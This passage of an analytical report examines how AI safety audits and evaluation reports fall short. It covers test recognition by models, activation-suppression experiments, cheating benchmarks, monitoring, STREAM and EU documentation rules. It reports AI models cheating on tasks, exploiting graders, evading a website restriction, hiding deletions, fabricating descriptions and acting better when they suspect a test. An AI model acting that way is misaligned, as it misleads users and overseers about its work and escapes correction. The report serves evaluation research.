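The limit is much higher if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 520 sessions can reveal how it behaves with real users, so the limit is 3/520, or about 0.58%.

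| Tests the model recognises | Sessions that reveal its usual behaviour | 95% upper limit | Possible cases in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 0.12% | 11,500 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 0.23% | 23,000 |
| 80% | 520 | 0.58% | 58,000 |
| 95% | 130 | 2.3% | 230,000 |
| All | 0 | None | Any number |

Making tests more realistic can therefore help as much as running more of them. If the model recognised 60% of tests instead of 80%, the number of informative sessions would double. If it recognised every test, running more of the same tests would not lower the limit.

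Anthropic's audit does not fully fit this calculation. Its scenarios are mostly edge cases chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so a given act is probably less common in ordinary use than in the audit. But nobody knows how often real users create such situations, and the scenarios cannot cover problems that nobody thought of. The sessions also come in pairs, with one description per pair. If the second session in each pair always turned out like the first, the audit would amount to 1,300 independent sessions, and the limit would be 0.23% even if the model recognised none of them as tests. If the scoring model detected only half of the bad acts, the limit would double again.

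The audit did find cases of some behaviours, such as Opus 4.8 still occasionally complying with extreme requests for misuse. The calculation is more relevant to behaviours that never appeared. For example, Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 4.8 pursues dangerous goals of its own across different situations. That is good evidence that the problem is not common, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't occur once in 10,000 sessions.

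### How well Opus 4.8 recognises tests

Nobody has published the share of tests that Opus 4.8 recognises. The 79% figure in its system card measures something else. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested whether an early version of the model would sabotage safety research while working as a research assistant inside an AI company. AISI found no case in which the model did so spontaneously.

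AISI also asked Opus 4.8 to tell real sessions from artificial ones. The model "reliably" distinguished AISI's own tests from real use, but the card gives no percentage. It scored 79% on a harder task, telling real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks. Mythos Preview also scored 79%, and Opus 4.7 scored 68%. Guessing would score 50% if there were equal numbers of real and copied sessions.

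A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so otherwise, so AISI also recorded how often the models mentioned a possible test unprompted. In the sabotage test, the rate was 26.3% for Opus 4.8 and 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In another test, AISI inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt and let the model continue, and the rates were 1.2% and 3.4%. Since the rate depends so much on the test, a single figure for a model's evaluation awareness would be misleading. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

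Anthropic ran a similar check on its own audit. It asked Opus 4.8 at the end of each transcript how likely the session was to be artificial, and compared the answers with those for 89 real sessions from its employees. The model easily picked out sessions in which the investigator had invented everything. Anthropic finds this concerning because it has put far more effort into making these sessions realistic than most testers do.

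Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognising sessions on the isolated computers as tests. This is encouraging, but the model may have found those transcripts realistic because they consisted almost entirely of text from real sessions, with a few artificial turns at the end. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious model could easily give false answers when asked whether a session is a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Opus 4.8 tried to get past a restriction on which websites it could visit. In one case, it noted that this was becoming evasion but went ahead because it was doing "a legitimate data-retrieval task in an evaluation sandbox". Tests of this kind of behaviour could make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. The 80% example is pessimistic because it assumes that the model always behaves well when it recognises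 a test.

### Suppressing the signal of a test

Anthropic tried to find out how Opus 4.8 would behave if it were less aware of being tested. The researchers first recorded the model's activations as it read two nearly identical sentences, one about an AI in a test with a simulated user and the other about an AI in conversation with a user. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a rough internal signal for "this is a test". They found two more signals using text about monitoring and about agents that behave differently when unobserved.

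They then partly suppressed one signal at a time while the model went through 200 of the audit's scenarios. Whichever of the three signals they suppressed, Opus 4.8 mentioned tests less often and behaved moderately worse. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, leaving out important facts and giving answers that did not match its reasoning. Behaviours that had been almost absent, such as seeking power, remained rare.

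However, interfering with a model's activations can change its behaviour whatever the signal represents. As a control, the researchers suppressed signals unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. This also made the model behave worse and mention tests less, though mostly by smaller amounts. Suppressing one of these control signals reduced mentions of tests about as much as suppressing the real signals did. All the interventions lowered the quality of the model's output, so some of the bad behaviour may have come from confusion.

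Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness "may modestly increase" the model's honesty and thoroughness. This is fair, because the real signals affected behaviour more than the controls did. But the experiment cannot show how large the effect of awareness is. A better version would use many more controls, each adjusted to damage the output as much as the real signals do.

The effect across the whole audit could be smaller, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model mentioned tests more often than usual, and the investigators could not use the isolated computers, which make sessions seem more realistic. On the other hand, the researchers only partly suppressed the signals, so some awareness may have remained.

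### Objections to the card

One critic of the card considers it unusually thorough but argues, for three reasons, that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods allow. The critic does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Anthropic relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may omit relevant thoughts. Its training data review found a 0.1% rate of suspect reasoning about graders, but could count only what Opus 4.8 wrote down. When Anthropic translated the model's activations into words, it found signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the instructions nor the model's output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

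The critic compares the 0.5% with the 0.1% but concedes that even this comparison is loose. The 0.5% includes episodes whose instructions mentioned grading, and Anthropic thinks many of those may be harmless. Anthropic also calls the method preliminary and does not trust it to give precise rates. The rates are averages over training, so they may not apply to the finished model. The critic and Anthropic mostly agree here, since Anthropic says that reading the written reasoning may not be enough to detect thoughts about graders.

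The critic argues that the suppression experiment weakens the audit under either interpretation. If awareness of being tested makes Opus 4.8 more honest, the model may be less honest with real users. If the experiment failed to isolate that awareness, Anthropic cannot use the small effect as reassurance.

Anthropic offers three replies. Opus 4.8 rated the simulated sessions as less realistic only in relative terms, so it may still have found them plausible. Its behaviour changed only modestly in the suppression experiment. A closer study of Mythos Preview found no hidden reasoning about tests in most of its conversations, though this is the weakest reply because Mythos Preview is a different model. The critic's argument is sound but slightly too strong. If awareness of being tested had been preventing a great deal of bad behaviour, reducing that awareness, even crudely, would probably have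 changed the model's behaviour more.

The critic also says the model spotted AISI's tests with 79% accuracy. According to the card, the model's accuracy was 79% on the synthetic copies and may have been higher on the tests themselves.

Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored how closely the successor followed Claude's constitution. A version of Opus 4.7 also helped run the audit. Models with similar training may miss the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

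Anthropic tested whether its models favour their own family by asking them to score transcripts labelled as the work of either Claude or another company's AI. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favouritism, but Opus 4.7, which had done much of the judging, was slightly lenient towards Claude, by up to 0.4 points out of 10. The critic points out that the test covers only favouritism caused by a label. It could therefore miss cases where two models ignore the label but overlook the same kind of lie.

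The card contains a better answer to this objection. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, and AISI ran a smaller public audit called Petri on models from several companies. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored every transcript from its 346 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had the best results of any publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures that Anthropic reports, so its good results are unlikely to come only from lenient scoring by related models. However, Petri simulates all its users and tools, so it does little to solve the problem of models recognising tests.

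Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the alignment section was fair. The review identified no false statements, but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 games its training. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally measure this better. The review was useful, although another Claude model wrote it.

### What outside comparisons of cheating establish

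Each developer designs its own audit, so readers cannot easily compare one company's system card with another's. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, gave the same tasks to models from several developers and published the results in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that was asked to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

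| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true cheating rate on these tasks could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to the best Gemini 4 model's. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and every model faced the same scenarios, so the gap is good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on tasks of this kind.

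Applying the percentages to other tasks would be risky. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more often when given instructions against cheating. In an earlier review, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a set of similar puzzles. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

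The ranking of developers can also change from one test to another. In July 2026, AISI published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The two Claude models cheated less than the three OpenAI models, whereas an OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's test. The two studies used different tasks and model versions, so both results can be correct.

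AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower limits, because the detector may have missed some cases. Asking the models directly would not have solved this, because most of them did not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reading their reasoning helped only in some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one pattern in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

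The models cheated even though these tasks were plainly artificial. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described another British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Tests can therefore still expose bad behaviour in models that can recognise them.

A high cheating rate is more informative than a low one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most runs, a company has good reason to run its own tests before letting the model work unsupervised on similar tasks. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the model seldom cheats, or that it is better at recognising a test. Gray Swan could investigate this by asking each model to tell its scenarios from real work, as AISI did, and publishing the model's accuracy next to its cheating rate.

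A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private tests to AI developers. It publishes its full data for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least check the scores.

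### Evidence from real use

A developer can avoid some of these problems by monitoring its models in real use. A model may still treat a real session as a possible test, but monitoring captures the behaviour that users get. The samples are also much larger than in any audit.

Anthropic monitors its evaluations and most of its employees' use of its models. Before releasing Opus 4.8, it found attempts to get past the website restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, which would still allow nearly 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs. In a few other cases, the model retried a failed request despite instructions not to, because it gave priority to the overall goal. Anthropic does not report how many outputs it checked, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or put an upper limit on how often behaviours it never saw might occur.

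Monitoring also produces errors. Suppose a bad act occurs in one session in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these acts but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. In 10 million sessions, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 bad acts and about 10,000 harmless sessions. People would have to check nearly 11,000 alerts, or a random sample of them, to estimate the true rate. A model may also hide misbehaviour from a monitor, although Anthropic found Opus 4.8 generally no better at this than Opus 4.7.

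The developer also needs to know the 90%, which it can estimate by planting known examples of bad behaviour among the sessions. If reviewers then confirmed no real cases in 10 million sessions, the 95% upper limit would be 3 divided by 9 million, or about three cases in 10 million sessions. The audit's limit was 11,500 cases in 10 million sessions, even assuming the model never recognised a test.

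This works best for acts that leave a log, which many lies do not. Anthropic has had some success in looking for signs of lying inside the model. When a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that was not there, it made up a description, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing. But an internal signal associated with missing attachments was active. A monitor could look for that signal without knowing what the user had meant to attach, although such monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

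Monitoring real use also cannot replace tests before release, because it would reveal a dangerous act only once it was too late to prevent it. Developers can make these tests more realistic by starting them from real sessions, as Anthropic does in part of its audit. After release, they can check whether the rates they measured in tests match the rates in real use, as a hospital compares predicted deaths with actual ones. Outsiders cannot see the logs, so they would need the developer to publish the number of sessions it monitored, the share of planted examples it caught and the number of confirmed cases of each behaviour.

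## What STREAM requires of safety evaluation reports

System cards have no fixed format, so each developer decides how much to explain about its tests. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria in six categories. STREAM is short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and like TRIPOD it covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is.

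McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking for specifics. For example, they ask what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answer key, instead of asking how the developer created the test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting the fuller version. Developers get no credit for details that appear only in another paper and not in the model report itself.

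### The six categories and their clinical counterparts

| STREAM category | What a report has to disclose | Nearest entries in TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The skill tested and the danger it relates to, the scores that would count as strong evidence, a sample question and answer | Intended use (3b), outcome (8a) |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote and checked the answer key, how people or a model graded the answers | Sample size (10), assessors of the outcome (8b) |
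| Model elicitation (3) | Version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | Type of model (12c) |
| Model performance (3) | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Measures and results (12e, 23a) |
| Baseline performance (5) | Scores of human experts, or the reason for leaving them out and another comparison | None |
| Results interpretation (5) | Conclusion about risk, evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, time for review, disagreements | Protocol and registration (18c–d), in part |

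STREAM has stricter requirements than the clinical checklists for explaining how to interpret a score. A clinical study can report an AUC of 0.63 without stating what value would be too low. For full credit under STREAM, a developer has to state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous skill, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of the invented examples that McCaslin and colleagues provide, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks an expert's laboratory skills, and more testing is needed if the score is higher.

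STREAM requires less information about sample size than TRIPOD+AI does. A developer must give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a test, explain how it chose them, but it doesn't have to justify the number. STREAM does require a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, a requirement that TRIPOD-LLM dropped.

STREAM's elicitation criteria have almost no counterpart in reporting standards for clinical prediction models. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. A clinical risk equation gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, but a language model may fail a question when it answers immediately and pass when it can reason first. Readers need details of the elicitation to judge whether a low score reflects limited ability or inadequate testing.

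The last category covers how the developer used the test results. A report has to explain how they affected the release and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. It also has to state how long the safety team had to consider the results and whether anyone disagreed.

Some STREAM criteria still accept an explanation in place of a result. For example, a developer that never tested its model under alternative conditions can get full credit by explaining why. STREAM handles secrecy better than TRIPOD+AI, which accepts "proprietary" as a restriction on access. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out hazardous details only if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publicly confirms what it saw.

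### How three developers' reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators applied the standard to reports that developers had published before it existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of Gemini. All three researchers then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to comment.

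They counted 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as grading by people or by a model. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria for some test, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven.

Scores for individual tests were much lower than this combined score. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Other developers' reports would probably have scored lower, since Reed and colleagues left out companies that published too little to compare.

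The seven unmet criteria included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Developers may have withheld the first two for security or commercial reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

The o3 report contains both a good and a poor example of reporting. In the good one, OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols so that the model had to write its own answers. Readers therefore knew not to compare the score with results from the original version.

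On a virology test, however, the report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score of 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the test, later tested both models with a harder format that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned that recommendation. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but could also have warned readers that an easier test might hide a difference between strong models.

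Google left human scores out of the Gemini report, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. In that comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favour because the experts took the test in a harder format. Of the three companies' reports, only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

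Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test measured factual recall or planning. With only 33 questions, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

### Reporting since then

Repeating this exercise with 2026 reports would show whether developers have improved. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but other comparisons use looser standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found minimal detail and no quantitative results in Meta's account of its weapons-related tests. According to the November edition, an Anthropic system card described the test environment, the tools, the comparisons with humans and other models, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out.

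Outside testers can also supply some of the missing information. SecureBio reports in its summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. The model outscored every expert on the tests with fixed questions. STREAM would also require an estimate of how the tested versions differed from the one OpenAI released.

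The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* because a report can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. This concern is reasonable, but it applies much less to evaluations of honesty, since a published example of a model lying about its work doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

### Missing details in public test results

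Reporting gaps also occur outside weapons tests. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their database combines results from developers and outsiders with descriptions of the benchmarks, and a website flags missing information.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. None of the results from tests in which a model acts as an agent included the required plan and limits for the evaluation.

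Developers seemed to disclose less than outsiders. Both had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these cases, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The difference may come partly from how Reuel and colleagues collected the data. Many results come from testing software that can record settings automatically, whereas a developer may have described its settings in a document that the database did not include.

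The same caution applies to the descriptions of benchmarks. The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 desired fields (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks were matched with a separate record of their design and limitations, so the median benchmark was bound to look poorly documented, though its original paper may contain more information.

Independent checks were rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Chance or different settings can explain some of these differences, but readers usually cannot check the settings. The website for the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* describes an absent field as "a claim not made". This is fair, since the tester may have used a sensible setting and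 failed to record it.

*EvalCards*, an earlier proposal with a similar name, has a simpler form. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary that lists each ability tested, the benchmark, the measure and the prompting method. They also want developers to name a team to handle challenges to published results and to set deadlines for its replies. Neither version of TRIPOD gives readers a comparable way to dispute a claim.

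Dhar and colleagues filled in the summary for three models, including an assistant from the OLMo 2 family. Ai2 had reported the assistant's safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets. A model could reach that average by scoring 95 on five datasets and 8.6 on the sixth, which might be the one a reader cares about. Someone could rerun the tests because the weights are open, but readers wouldn't need to if Ai2 had published all six scores.

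### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

STREAM's criteria deal with capability, which is what a model can do when a skilled tester tries to get the most out of it. Honesty, flattery and cheating are tendencies, which concern what a model does in particular circumstances and how often. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could easily extend STREAM to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but tests in those fields often measure capabilities too.

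Developers don't always separate capabilities from behaviours. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) organises its safety tests by "safety-relevant behaviors", but gives advanced scientific knowledge as an example of what a risk can involve. Knowledge is a capability, since a model can have it and still refuse to help a terrorist. Readers need a different test to learn whether the model refuses.

Repeated attempts show why the two kinds of test need different reports. If a model solves a hard problem in 30% of attempts, allowing five independent attempts and keeping the best raises the success rate to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). That is a fair measure of danger, because a malicious user can also try five times.

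Suppose a model lies in 2% of conversations. If the tester runs each test five times and keeps only the worst result, the reported rate rises to 9.6%. If the tester keeps only the most honest result, it falls almost to zero. Neither figure is the rate at which the model lies to a user who asks once. A single success can be enough to prove that a model has a dangerous skill. Because a single lie shows only that the model sometimes lies, a report on honesty has to give a rate and the conditions in which the tester measured it.

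### An honesty test under STREAM

In a hypothetical test, a coding assistant has to fix a fault in a program, run the program's tests and report back. The testing tool is broken and returns an error, so an honest report says that the tests did not run. The developer writes 200 such tasks and runs each one five times. In 30 of the 1,000 runs (3%), the assistant claims that the tests passed.

| STREAM criterion | Answer for this test | Change needed |
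|---|---|---|
| Danger | Users release faulty software because they trust the report | Drop the references to attackers and weapons |
| Decisive scores | A 3% rate shows a problem, but even 0% would not rule out other lies | Limit the conclusion to similar tasks |
| Sample item | One task with its log and the assistant's report | None |
| Number of items and scoring | 200 tasks, five runs each; a false claim counts as a failure | None |
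| Grading | Another model reads each report, and people check a sample | None |
| Version | The released model with its usual system prompt | Estimate any difference in behaviour, not in capability |
| Safeguards | The same as in the product | Explain any that were off |
| Elicitation | Ordinary instructions and one attempt per run | Ask for typical conditions, not the best possible performance |
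| Uncertainty | About 1% to 6% | Allow for repeated runs of the same task |
| Other conditions | Rates with a deadline, and with an instruction to report problems | Require results, not a reason for having none |
| Baseline | The previous model on the same tasks | Make human scores optional |
| Decision | The rate that would have delayed the release | None |

If the 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of false claims would be about 2% to 4%. But if all 30 false claims came from the same six tasks, with the assistant making the claim every time, the developer would have evidence from only 200 independent tasks, and the interval would be about 1% to 6%. STREAM requires the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, but a developer could still comply by reporting the narrower interval.

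The grading criteria work well unchanged. Since 97% of the reports are honest, a grading model that labels every report honest would agree with human checkers 97% of the time but catch no lies. STREAM suggests statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and would be zero for this grader.

A human baseline is less useful here than in a biology test. Few users would accept a false report from software just because human programmers sometimes make them too. A comparison with the previous model would show whether the rate of false reports had fallen, but the rate could still be too high after several small improvements. The developer should therefore also state what rate it considers acceptable.

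### What STREAM would have to add

An honesty report should show how realistic the test looked to the model, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Suppose the assistant wrote in 400 of the 1,000 runs that the broken tool might be staged, and made 2 false claims in those runs (0.5%) and 28 in the other 600 (4.7%). The published rate of 3% would understate how often it makes false claims to users whose requests look real. The two groups of tasks may differ in other ways, and the assistant won't always write down its suspicions, so the developer should also report how accurately the assistant tells test sessions from real ones. Reuel and colleagues already list "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the matters to address before a test, and a reporting standard could require developers to include awareness in their results.

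STREAM would also need a criterion for separating lies from mistakes. In this test, the log shows that the assistant received the error message before claiming success, but it could have misread the message. The developer should therefore report how it handled such ambiguous cases.

Developers should state where the tasks came from and how closely they match real use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends naming the contexts of use an evaluation is meant to inform. If the developer drew the 200 tasks at random from customers' work and broke the testing tool in each, the 3% would apply to those customers when their testing tools fail. If it wrote the tasks to tempt the assistant, the figure could help compare models but would be a poor estimate of the rate customers would see.

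The developer should disclose whether it trained the assistant on similar tasks. An assistant trained on tasks with broken testing tools may learn to report that fault but still make false claims about a file it never opened. Results on a kind of obstacle left out of training would help show whether the assistant's honesty extends beyond the tasks it was trained on.

Even with these additions, a developer could run ten honesty tests and publish only the two with the best results. STREAM grades only the tests that appear in a report, so both could get full marks. A standard for conduct should require developers to list every honesty test they ran on the released model, with the results, and to all run the same small set of tests.

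A benchmark also cannot measure how much harm a false report does, because that depends on whether users believe it. To measure that harm, researchers could randomly assign programmers to work with or without the assistant and count the faults in the software they release. STREAM does not cover such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for them and recommends keeping the model version fixed during the trial.

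## What the EU Code of Practice makes developers document

STREAM is voluntary, so developers can ignore any of its criteria, but the European Union's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under guidelines described in the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The models behind all the leading chatbots qualify.

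The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until a year later.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of developers' main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

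The Act's annexes set the minimum contents. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* lists what developers must document for every general-purpose model, including its intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Annex XII* contains a shorter list of information for companies that build on the model.

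The first two duties do not apply to a developer that releases its model under a free and open licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. This exemption makes sense because outsiders learn more about a model's behaviour by running it than by reading a description. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and exempt developers must still publish the training summary.

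A company can show that it meets its legal duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

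### Who sees the Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each entry show whether it is meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies, which build products on the model. No entry is meant for the public. Developers must offer downstream companies the entries marked for them without waiting for a request. Regulators receive theirs only if the AI Office asks for them, states its purpose and limits the request to what it strictly needs.

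| Entry | Who can get it | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | All three | Match a test result to a model |
| File hash or service address | AI Office, national authorities | Check that a file is the stated model |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | All three | Learn the general type of network |
| Exact number of parameters | AI Office | Estimate the computing power used in training |
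| Number of parameters, as one of eight ranges | National authorities, downstream companies | Compare models by rough size |
| Intended or prohibited uses | All three | Decide which situations to test |
| Training process and reasons for key choices | AI Office, national authorities | Look for training that could reward bad behaviour |
| Types of data, general sources and cleaning | All three | Judge which subjects and languages the model may know |
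| How the developer obtained, selected and labelled data | AI Office, national authorities | Look for a bias in the labelling |
| Computing power for training | AI Office; national authorities get the order of magnitude | Check which legal duties apply |
| Energy for training | AI Office, national authorities | Assess the environmental cost |
| Required hardware and software | Downstream companies | Install the model |

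Most of these entries don't cover honesty. A customer service assistant can have a documented architecture, documented energy use and a sensible list of intended uses, and still lie about refunds.

The training entry looks more promising because it covers what the model "is designed to optimise for", but the Form's own example answer would fit a flattering chatbot as well as an honest one. It describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values. A developer could mention something like Claude Opus 4.7's business training within the recommended 400 words, but the entry does not go to downstream companies, which have to decide whether to let the model negotiate.

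The identity entries can help readers link a test result to the right model. But for models that run on the developer's own computers, the Form accepts the address of the service as proof of authenticity, and that address can stay the same when the model changes. For example, OpenAI could have given the same address before and after the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The Form has no entry for test results or known faults. Yet Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, and the information for downstream companies to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A downstream company could read every entry meant for it without learning how often the model invents facts, and would have to ask the developer separately.

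### What the parameter count is for

A regulator can use the number of parameters to check which rules a model falls under. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a typical language model, this rule of thumb gives the approximate computing power used in pre-training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Form's example entries include a model of 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and a dataset of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which give about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. With twice as much text, the same model would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would come under the extra duties. If a developer reported that total as 8 × 10²⁴, the AI Office could see that it was inconsistent with the parameter and token counts. A mismatch would justify questions but would not prove the answer false, because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and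 overestimates the total for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

The parameter count can therefore be empty about conduct and still do legal work, because the duties it helps to trigger include testing.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

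### OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra

The training summary is the only public document in this group. It is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it would be unfair to fault it if readers can't use it to predict a model's behaviour, but it is still worth checking whether they can.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. It follows the Commission's template:

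| Subject | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three bands |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Commercial licences | Neither "yes" nor "no", but "other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Private data from other third parties | Yes, covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Most relevant websites crawled | Categories such as academic repositories and government resources |
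| Users' conversations | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
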